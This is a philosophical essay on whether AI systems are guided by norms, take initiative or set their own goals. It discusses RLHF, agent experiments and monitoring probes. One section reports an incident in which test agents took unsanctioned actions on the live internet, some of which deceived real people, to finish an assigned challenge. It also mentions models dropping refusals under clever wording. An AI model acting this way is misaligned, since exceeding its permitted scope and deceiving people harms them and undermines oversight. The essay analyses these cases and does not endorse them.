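It is less clear that the norm guides the agent. The agent that cares only about money treats the ticket rule as just another price. Castelfranchi (2013) holds that people ideally follow norms from a sense of duty rather than to avoid sanctions. Engineers could give the agent a preference for compliance as such, so that it would buy a ticket even if there were no inspectors. That is closer to guidance, because the rule itself would explain the purchase. But such an agent would also obey a misprinted rule, unless it could assess whether the rule made sense.

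### Boundaries and the capacity to stop

Sarma would object that if an agent weighs a norm against its other preferences, the norm is only a strong preference, not a boundary. Sarma derives two conditions for being governed by norms. The first, *incommensurability*, is the capacity to keep some boundaries out of every trade-off. The second, *apophatic responsiveness*, is the capacity to suspend an activity when an alarm signals a threat to such a boundary, even if continuing would have the highest expected value.

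Sarma argues that the alarm can't work by inference. Any finite system's reasoning sometimes fails, and a monitor that reasons about whether the system is working properly relies on the same fallible capacity. That monitor would need its own monitor, and so on. Sarma concludes that the alarm must interrupt the process directly. One example is a flight through a storm in which the instruments contradict each other. The autopilot keeps calculating from meaningless readings, whereas the human pilot recognises that she must stop relying on them.

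Neither condition requires initiative, because an assistant that had never done anything unprompted could still respond by stopping halfway through a task. The conditions also place no requirement on where the system's goals came from. They don't require the ability to do otherwise either, since an agent that couldn't ignore its alarm would satisfy them particularly well.

But they are too strict if they apply to every norm that guides an agent. Suppose a nurse reaches her 48-hour limit when her replacement is late and a patient is bleeding. She rightly stays, although the limit guides her in an ordinary week. Sarma can say that only certain boundaries must be untradeable, and that the nurse's duty to the patient is one of them. But the limit is still a norm that guides her, even though she is willing to trade it. Stopping isn't always the safe choice either, since the pilot can stop relying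 on her instruments but has to keep flying the plane.

### Does a trained system maximise its reward?

Sarma argues that systems trained by optimisation can't meet the two conditions. His main target is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rank a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the rankings as a single number, and training adjusts the first model to earn higher numbers. Sarma says that because accuracy, politeness and safety all contribute to one score, any of them can be traded for enough of another. If accuracy earns 100 points, the system will give it up for 101 points of user satisfaction. Sarma also holds that the system can't really stop, because it always moves to the next-best output.

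Optimisation as such doesn't rule out firm boundaries. If $c(r)$ is the cost of a rota *r* and $h_i(r)$ the weekly hours it gives nurse *i*, the version of the rota software that excludes every week above 48 hours solves

$$\min_r \; c(r) \quad \text{subject to} \quad h_i(r) \leq 48 \text{ for every } i.$$

The program will not allow a forty-ninth hour, however large the saving. Sarma replies that such constraints control the optimiser from outside and can't cover situations nobody listed. This may be a good reason to deny that the limit guides the program, but it is a different objection from the claim that an optimiser will trade anything away for a large enough gain.

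Sarma's claim about trained systems depends on the idea that maximising an objective determines every step the system takes. Training adjusts the model's parameters θ to increase the average reward,

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[R(x,y)],$$

where *x* is a request, *y* an answer, $\pi_\theta$ the model's probabilities for different answers, and *R* the reward. When somebody later uses the model, the software picks words according to $\pi_\theta$, normally without calculating *R*. Even if the software always takes the most probable word, that need not be the word that leads to the highest reward. So a single reward number in training doesn't show that every step of the trained system maximises that number.

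A simple case shows what is wrong with the inference. Suppose the rota agent's training gives no reward for declining a request and

$$R = m - 10b$$

for approving one, where *m* is the manager's satisfaction, and *b* is 1 if the approval breaks the 48-hour limit and 0 otherwise. In training, *m* is always between 1 and 5. Two rules then earn the maximum reward:

- approve a request if and only if this increases *R*;
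- approve a request if and only if it keeps within the limit.

The two rules give the same answer in every training case. Suppose a desperate manager then makes a request that breaks the limit, with *m* equal to 20. Approval would earn 10 points and refusal none, so an agent following the reward-maximising rule would approve the request, while one following the other rule would decline it. We can't tell from the reward alone which rule the agent learned. It may have learned neither, because training is imperfect and a network may rely on an accidental feature of the examples.

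Sarma makes a similar point about people, arguing that evolution didn't make humans mere optimisers because selection for fitness produced creatures that carry out adaptations rather than maximise fitness. These adaptations follow their own internal logic and don't track fitness from moment to moment. But if selection can produce such mechanisms, it isn't clear why training can't. Sarma could answer that gradient descent happens not to produce them, but that would be an empirical claim, and Sarma presents the incompatibility as a formal result.

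The empirical evidence is less decisive than the formal argument. Sarma points out that language models flatter users, invent citations and drop their refusals when a request is cleverly worded. These failures show that many of the models' boundaries are weak. But people also flatter and give in to pressure, and Sarma counts this as a failure to use a capacity they have. Without the formal argument, similar failures don't show that a model lacks the capacity.

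Sarma's argument works better for a system that calculates an expected score for each possible action and always takes the action with the highest score, as the cost-minimising rota agent does. Many practical systems combine a trained model with other software. Sarma accepts that whether that software could supply the missing alarm depends on the particular design.

### A principled stop and a blown fuse

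A fuse in a plug detects when the current crosses a boundary, interrupts it directly by melting, and doesn't weigh the benefits of letting it flow. If these features were enough for a system to be guided by norms, a kettle with a fuse in its plug would be guided by norms. Sarma's own examples are similar, and include a hand that jerks away from a hot stove and a watchdog timer, which resets a computer when its main program hangs.

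Sarma notes that a genuine agent's alarm, unlike the watchdog timer, is part of the agent and responds to a *normative* mismatch. Putting the fuse inside the kettle would hardly make the kettle's stopping more principled, so the normative mismatch must be the important difference. But a fuse with the wrong rating also blows when the current is safe, and nothing in the fuse distinguishes this from a justified stop.

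The difference between stopping on principle and merely being caused to stop seems to lie in a wider ability to apply the norm to new cases, recognise false alarms and find a permissible way to continue. Suppose a nurse about to give an injection stops because the name on the chart isn't the patient's. She would also have stopped if the name had been right but the date of birth wrong, because she understands that the check is there to identify the patient. If a colleague explains that the patient changed her name last week, the nurse can verify this and carry on. If someone asks why she stopped, she can give the mismatch as her reason, since it was not merely the cause.

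This creates a difficulty for Sarma, who says that norms, unlike rules, cover situations nobody foresaw. An agent usually has to interpret such a situation to recognise a breach, which looks like inference, yet the regress argument requires an alarm that doesn't infer. A simple alarm resembles a fuse, but one that understands the norm is open to the same doubts as monitors that reason.

The best way to avoid an endless series of checks is to drop the demand for an infallible monitor. A pharmacist who adds up a dose a second time may repeat her mistake, but she often catches it, and a colleague who checks her work catches more. Practice can also make recognition immediate, so that an experienced nurse senses that something is wrong before she can say what, then works out whether she was right. This combination of quick alarm and later review fits Sarma's pilot well. But if training can produce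 quick recognition in people, Sarma needs another reason to deny that it could do so in a machine.

### Giving and asking for reasons

The philosopher Robert Brandom locates norms among people rather than inside an agent. He holds that being bound by a norm means having a certain status in the practice of giving and asking for reasons. Participants attribute commitments and entitlements to one another, which he calls scorekeeping.

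Brandom's account is mostly about how norms *bind* an agent, so it comes closer to answerability than to guidance. Suppose a nurse says that Priya can't work on Saturday because she would reach 52 hours. Her colleagues can hold her to what follows from this, for instance that nobody else with 44 hours can take the same eight-hour shift. If one of them shows that Priya gave away her Thursday shift, the nurse loses her entitlement to the claim and should withdraw it. She has these commitments whether or not she feels bound by them, just as a witness who lies is still bound to tell the truth.

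This status requires a participant to be open to challenge and to answer for what she says. It doesn't obviously require initiative, since she could do both while speaking only when asked. It also doesn't require her to have chosen her final goals.

*Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026) argues that language models lack this status. People decide whether a model's output is correct, bear responsibility for using it and determine whether it counts as a reason for anything. The model produces sentences for others to assess, but doesn't keep score itself. Fenoglio thinks greater capability wouldn't change this, because the status depends on a position in a practice, not on what a system can do in isolation. Participants must be able to challenge and sanction one another, and to bear the consequences when they lose an entitlement.

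One can object that models already do something like scorekeeping when they point out that a user has contradicted herself, or withdraw a claim after a challenge. Some also have a limited ability to report on their own internal states. Fenoglio discusses experiments in which a researcher inserted the representation of a known concept into a model's internal activity. This sometimes influenced what the model reported about itself, but not reliably. Fenoglio replies that such results show causal connections inside the model but do not show that anyone can properly hold it to its reports. Fenoglio also notes that other philosophers think a sufficiently complex system could in principle have the rationality, interactivity and normative judgement that moral agency requires.

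Monti (2026), in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, reaches a verdict similar to Fenoglio's but bases it on Jürgen Habermas's philosophy. For Habermas, speakers who want to understand each other claim that what they say is true, that it is appropriate and that they mean it. These claims rest on the speaker's relations to the physical world, to other people and to her own inner life. Monti argues that language models lack these relations, so they can perform well in conversation without being communicative agents. A model that could show which sources had shaped its answer would come closer to being a communicative agent but still wouldn't be one. Monti's objection would still apply if people decided to treat models as participants, because it concerns what the models lack, not only how people treat them.

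Fenoglio's argument is more vulnerable to such a decision. Suppose a hospital requires the rota agent to answer any nurse's objection with reasons, and removes its authority to book shifts after three unjustified breaches. The agent can also challenge the ward manager, who must answer when it points out that she approved a 52-hour week. It speaks only when someone makes a request or raises an objection, and the hospital still sets its goal. Fenoglio leaves open whether such an arrangement could give an artificial system normative standing. A sceptic may say that losing its authority wouldn't be a real sanction because it wouldn't matter to the agent. On that view, normative standing depends on what the agent is like as well as on its place in the practice, and Brandom's account can't settle the dispute about language models by itself.

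## Do present AI systems start activity or set goals?

People call AI agents "autonomous" for several reasons that have little to do with one another. It helps to separate four things that a system might do, with the rota agent as the example:

- *Begin without a prompt.* The agent starts to check next month's leave although nobody has asked it to do anything.
- *Form instrumental goals.* The manager wants a cheap rota, so the agent sets out to learn which nurses like night shifts.
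- *Act outside its instructions.* It uses another ward's staff records without permission, because someone there could fill a gap.
- *Revise a final goal.* It concludes that a cheap rota isn't worth having for its own sake, and stops pursuing one.

A system chooses its own goals only when it revises a final goal. It can begin unprompted, devise its own means and exceed its instructions while still serving the goal that people gave it. Chai and Railton mention a robotic vacuum cleaner that periodically sets off to check the floor for dust. It begins without a prompt, but only to clean. They also discuss AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself and found entirely new moves. Its developers argued that it played better as they removed human input, but its goal was still to win, however independent its play became.

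### Rewriting the landscape

*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) applies the three conditions of the 2009 enactive definition to language models such as ChatGPT. It concludes that these models are not autonomous agents, but is less firm about one condition than about the other two.

Language models don't meet the condition of *individuality* because they don't produce or maintain themselves. People and machines keep them running in an environment that people set up. It is also hard to say what the individual would be. It could be the text the model is processing, the fixed set of mathematical operations that transforms the text, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it computes.

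Language models do not meet the *normativity* condition because nothing is at stake for them. A bacterium that does the wrong thing may disintegrate, but ChatGPT is in no such danger, and its standards come from an error measure that engineers applied in training. Barandiaran and Almendros call its behaviour "purpose-structured" because it learned from texts that people wrote for their own purposes, but they deny that ChatGPT itself has purposes. They add that a model can usually find mistakes in its earlier output when asked, but never does so unprompted.

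The case for *interactional asymmetry* in present AI systems is mixed. On its own, a language model only reacts to a prompt, following a fixed, though probabilistic, path to its next output. But each output becomes part of the next input, and engineers have built on this feedback by giving models longer memories, having them plan in steps and evaluate their own work, connecting them to tools, and letting several of them interact. Barandiaran and Almendros concede that such additions make a model more of a source of its interactions, and write that models can then partially escape their reactive nature "by rewriting the landscape they roll through".

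Suppose the rota agent writes itself a note on Monday to check Friday's swaps, and the software shows it the note on Friday. The agent's own earlier activity then helps determine what it does. Barandiaran and Almendros still deny that it is an agent, because a longer memory doesn't give it a self-maintaining organisation or norms that arise from one. Anyone who doesn't think agency requires these can accept their analysis of asymmetry but reject their conclusion.

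Their analysis covers systems up to the middle of 2025. At that time, they thought it too early to say whether models could even operate *as if* they were agents, because errors accumulate when nobody is there to correct them. They imagine a cake recipe that is 98 per cent accurate, but in which eggshells go into the mixture and the mixture goes into the fridge. Suppose that a task has 50 steps and that an agent gets each one right 98 per cent of the time. The probability that it makes no mistake is

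$$0.98^{50} \approx 0.36.$$

If the agent corrects half of its mistakes, the probability rises to $0.99^{50}$, or about 0.61. So an agent that can correct its own errors can work alone for much longer.

Agents have since become better at long tasks, though people often help them. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's agents can now carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone intervened at least once in more than half of the successful attempts.

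### Eighteen runs with no task

An agent with a task will pursue it, so finding out whether it would do anything else requires removing the task. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, did this with six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google, running each model three times for ten cycles. Whenever an agent finished a response, the software immediately started it again, and the response became a private note to itself for the next cycle. The agents could only store and search memories and send messages to a human operator, who replied but usually didn't start conversations.

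The agents were active in all 18 runs. In seven, they invented projects and worked on them over several cycles. In another seven, they philosophised about their own nature, and in the remaining four they designed experiments on their own thinking. OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 took up projects in all six of their combined runs. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 philosophised in all three of its runs, while xAI's Grok 4 did something different each time.

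One of the o3 agents began by reviewing, from its own knowledge, how ants find food. Ants mark good routes with chemicals called pheromones, and programmers have copied the method to solve routing problems. The agent proposed adding "negative pheromones" to mark bad routes, worked out some of the mathematics, and wrote a program to test the idea. It could not run the program, so in the last cycle it reasoned through the code instead and found four bugs.

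This is good evidence that a model can form instrumental goals. The outline, the mathematics and the program all served the project, and nobody had asked for any of them. The agent also found bugs without the operator pointing to any errors, which counts against the claim that models never notice their mistakes unless someone prompts them. The software did prompt some kind of review by having each agent reflect and plan between cycles, but the agent itself found what was wrong.

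The runs are weaker evidence that models begin without a prompt. The software restarted the agents after every cycle, so they had no opportunity to stay idle and then start on their own. Szeider also told them in the prompt that they could do what they wanted and "must proactively choose what to explore". This instruction disqualifies the runs under the narrow definition of proactivity in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, which requires that no operative instruction prompted the behaviour. Similarly, a pupil whose teacher tells her to spend the afternoon reading anything she likes chooses the book, but she reads because she was told to.

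The agents also did not act outside their instructions. None asked for more capabilities or tried to continue after its session ended. As Szeider acknowledges, this result is only weak evidence of what they would do with more tools or over more than ten cycles.

Szeider thinks training on human writing is the most plausible explanation of the behaviour, and does not claim that the agents are self-aware. Some models behaved consistently across runs, which fits this explanation, though each model had only three runs. Szeider also used temperatures between 0 and 0.2, which make a model's output more repeatable. Low temperature can't fully explain the consistency, because Grok 4 ran at a temperature of 0 and was the least consistent of the six models.

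Although these agents had no task, the o3 agent's notes suggest that they did not choose their own final goals. The o3 agent came up with the ants itself, but the exploration came from its prompt, which described it as an agent "designed for continuous exploration". The agent then recorded its core objective as building a knowledge base "through continuous exploration".

### Goals that grow out of a history

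van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, set a different standard for when a system's goals are its own. They distinguish a system that merely keeps going by itself from one whose behaviour is authentic, meaning that it reflects what that particular system has experienced and learned. A Mars rover keeps going by itself, but on their view it is not up to the rover whether to explore. In their model, three factors influence what an agent does and which goals it forms:

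- its *accessible history*, meaning what it has learned and achieved so far;
- its *adaptive repertoire*, meaning the ways in which it can interact with its surroundings, which can grow;
- its *external environment*.

An agent's history, repertoire and environment influence what it does, and its actions in turn add to its history, change its environment and may extend its repertoire. A capuchin monkey, for example, is born with the goal of finding food. It learns from other monkeys to crack things open with a stone, and may then develop the new goal of cracking open whatever it finds. A capuchin with different companions might never develop this goal. Someone who knows capuchins can therefore predict roughly what a monkey will do, but an exact prediction would require knowing everything that has happened to it.

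Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil hold that every autonomous system starts with goals that a designer or, metaphorically, nature gave it. They therefore ask whether a machine can develop further goals while pursuing its first ones, and don't count the assigned goals against it.

They concluded that the language-model agents of 2023 were not yet agents, because each had only part of what their model of agency requires. Coscientist, a system built on GPT-4, could search the web, read documentation, run code and operate laboratory equipment to carry out a chemical reaction that someone had requested. It had a repertoire, but the repertoire was fixed, and the software reset its memory after each experiment.

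Each character in a simulated town called Smallville began with a paragraph about its job, relationships and personality. The software recorded what happened to the character, had it periodically summarise its experiences, and used the record to plan its next day. A researcher prompted one character to organise a Valentine's party. The character invited nine others, three of whom invited more, and those who accepted changed their plans. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think one could call these characters genuine agents *within the simulation*. The characters' creators disagree and compare them to animated Disney characters.

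van Lier and Muñoz-Gil suggested combining Smallville's memory with Coscientist's access to the real world, and expected that someone would soon build such a system. Parts of the combination are now in use. Szeider's agents built up a memory over ten cycles, though they couldn't affect the outside world. OpenAI's research agents work on real code and experiments, and can start further agents to help them. It remains unclear whether any of them keeps a history long and individual enough to shape its later goals, as the model requires.

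Even a system that met the requirement might lack goal choice, because the model doesn't distinguish new final goals from new instrumental ones. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil also mention octopuses that learn to hunt with certain fish and may then go looking for those fish. That goal is new and comes from the octopus's own history, but it serves the old goal of catching prey. A capuchin that kept cracking things open when it wasn't hungry, and had already learned that most of them were empty, would be a better candidate for a new final goal. None of the Smallville characters did anything like that. A character who changes her plans to go to a party may just be doing what the opening paragraph about her personality would suggest.

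### Nineteen unsanctioned actions

The clearest evidence that AI systems act outside their instructions comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities. AISI's *Incident Report* covers a cybersecurity challenge that the institute ran 122 times with seven models in July 2026. In August, AISI reported that agents in 10 of these runs had taken a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations.

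Of AISI's 122 runs, 43 used Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 35 used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, across 9 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent, so they were not 19 separate decisions to exceed the task. AISI has found no evidence that the actions caused harm.

AISI says that the agents did all this to complete the challenge it had set. Each run started with an assigned task, so the agents didn't start activity unprompted. They did form instrumental goals, and some of these involved deceiving people, which nobody had told them to do. Fourie treats the deception as anecdotal evidence of instrumental goals that nobody programmed. This is a fair description, because there were few cases and the testers had created unusual conditions by deliberately switching off some safety filters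 and allowing internet access.

The agents also acted outside their instructions by going beyond their task, but they didn't disobey a specific prohibition. AISI had not told them to avoid this kind of behaviour, because it assumed that models with safety training wouldn't need telling. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. That can't explain every case, because some agents acted the same way when they had what they needed to solve the challenge as intended.

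The incident provides no evidence that the agents revised a final goal. If anything, it suggests the opposite, since they kept pursuing the assigned goal despite strong reasons to give up or stop and ask. An agent that could weigh the challenge against the interests of the people it was deceiving might have left the challenge unsolved. AISI can't yet say when the agents understood that their actions were real, or how far they took the situation for a fictional test. It is therefore unclear how much they knew about what they were doing to people, but either way they were looking for ways to achieve a goal that someone else had set.

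There is now quite good evidence that AI systems take initiative in choosing means, including means that the people in charge would have forbidden. Such initiative can be alarming, but it does not show that the systems set their own goals, just as cheating to meet a sales target does not show that an employee chose the target.

### Who decides what is worth doing?

OpenAI's account of its own research shows the same division between means and ends in ordinary work. By mid-August 2026, its research organisation was using 3.1 working days of agent effort for every working day of human labour. Agents wrote code, monitored experiments and solved technical problems. Yet OpenAI says "people still set our research priorities". Its staff also choose which ideas and findings to follow up, and decide whether to expand, halt or release a system. When the company sorted its agents' output by type of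 work, high-level planning made up a minimal fraction.

The fraction is a rough guide at best, because it counts tokens (roughly, words), and a decision to cancel a project may take only one sentence. OpenAI's statement also describes whom the company allows to decide, which is different from who is able to. A junior doctor may follow a consultant's plans all week and still be capable of questioning them. The statement is therefore good evidence that these agents don't set the company's research goals, but it doesn't show whether they could assess such goals if allowed to.

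*Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (Facal, 2026) reports on a May 2026 meeting of philosophers and computer scientists, where participants in one panel discussion generally agreed that current AI systems pursue goals assigned from outside. One panellist, Clémence Bergerot, found rudimentary forms of all three enactive conditions in reinforcement learning systems, but noted that designers specify these systems' goals. Another, the philosopher Jeff Sebo, reserved the term "rational agency" for agents that can revise their beliefs and desires in light of reasons. He also warned against holding AI to stricter standards than people, since biology and upbringing shape people too.

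AI systems now sometimes get their goals directly from other AI systems. When one of OpenAI's agents starts a second agent to help it, the first agent sets the second one's task. This doesn't make the goal any more the second agent's own, and the goal still serves whatever the researcher asked for.

### How could anyone tell that a goal had changed?

Suppose the rota agent starts sharing Sunday shifts evenly and reports that it no longer thinks the cheapest rota is worth having. It might have revised its final goal. But it might still be minimising cost, if unfair rotas drive nurses away, or its training might have given it a habit of changing the rota whenever someone uses the word "unfair".

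An agent's own report can't settle whether it starts activity or sets goals. Szeider had all six models rate the records of the 18 runs on a ten-point scale, from no experience to the full experience of a human being. When a model rated another model's run, it took on that model's history as if it were its own. The ratings agreed poorly, with a correlation of 0.23, and a record's score depended heavily on which model rated it. The ratings were about experience rather than goals, but their disagreement is a reason to doubt what a model says about itself.

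It would be more informative to vary the circumstances and observe what the agent does. The three explanations predict different behaviour:

| Situation | Still minimising cost | Trained to react to complaints | Revised its goal for a reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair shifts cost more, even in the long run, and nobody complains | Returns to the cheap rota | Returns to the cheap rota | Keeps the shifts fair |
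| The records reveal a new unfairness that nobody has mentioned | Ignores it unless it costs money | Ignores it | Corrects it |
| A nurse complains, but the records show that her shifts are fair | Leaves the rota alone | Changes the rota | Explains, and leaves the rota alone |

The change should also last. A language model that reaches a new conclusion in one conversation normally starts the next without it, unless the software saves a record. Barandiaran and Almendros compare such models to Leonard Shelby in the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs. The rota agent could likewise leave itself a note to share out the Sundays. But if it would follow any note it found, it would be obeying its notes just as it obeys its manager. Researchers could test this by replacing the note with one that gives every Sunday to the same nurse without giving a reason.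 An agent that had revised its goal for a reason should at least question the new note.

The test must also exclude two kinds of change seen in bacteria. Horibe and Suzuki (2025), in *Agency at the Interface*, describe how bacteria swim towards sugars and amino acids but turn away when these become concentrated enough to harm the cell. The reversal serves the same need as before, even though it looks like a new goal. In their other case, a bacterium shuts down its genes for respiration when the temperature rises, because warmth usually means that oxygen is about to run out. If warmth stops predicting this, the bacteria can evolve a weaker response over generations, but no individual bacterium revises anything. An engineer who retrains the rota agent to prefer fair shifts brings about a similar change from outside, so the test must cover the agent's behaviour between one round of training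 and the next.

Horibe and Suzuki distinguish systems that generate their own objectives from systems whose objectives are assigned. They place artificial networks in the second group because designers choose the training objective. This distinction describes where a network's organisation came from, but it can't show whether a trained system has since given up one of its goals.

Researchers might also look inside the system. Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose to measure three traits from a model's internal activity: how rigid its preferences are, how independently it operates, and how persistently it pursues a goal. They would train a simple formula, called a linear probe, to estimate each trait, and would then adjust the trait by shifting the activity directly:

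$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v,$$

where *h* is a list of numbers that describes the activity in one layer of the network, *v* is the direction associated with the trait, and α sets the size of the shift. The advantage is that an agent can't mislead a probe as easily as it can mislead someone who only reads its output. The proposal still needs testing, and it concerns general traits, not particular goals. But if someone could build a probe for the goal of low cost, it might reveal whether that goal had weakened or whether the agent had only stopped mentioning it.

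Boddy and Joseph's measure would be misleading here because they count rigid preferences and persistent goals as signs of more agency. An agent that gave up a final goal for a good reason could score lower than one that would never give up a final goal. The AISI agents, which kept looking for a way to solve their challenge, would probably score high on persistence.

An agent could pass all of these tests because of a sufficiently broad trained disposition. But if that disposition is a general tendency to notice reasons against its goals, weigh them and act on the result, then it is an ability to revise goals for reasons, which people also acquire partly through upbringing. Keshet could still object that the reasons mean nothing to the agent, and no test of this kind would settle whether they do.

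A narrower disposition should fail in cases that its training didn't cover, but such cases are hard to find for a language model. Barandiaran and Almendros estimate that even GPT-3, a model from 2020, learned from the equivalent of about two million books. An argument about fairness that seems to change the agent's mind may have appeared thousands of times in its training data, along with the usual response. Researchers would learn more from cases that depend on facts specific to the ward, such as a shift that looks easy but that every nurse dreads because of one corridor.
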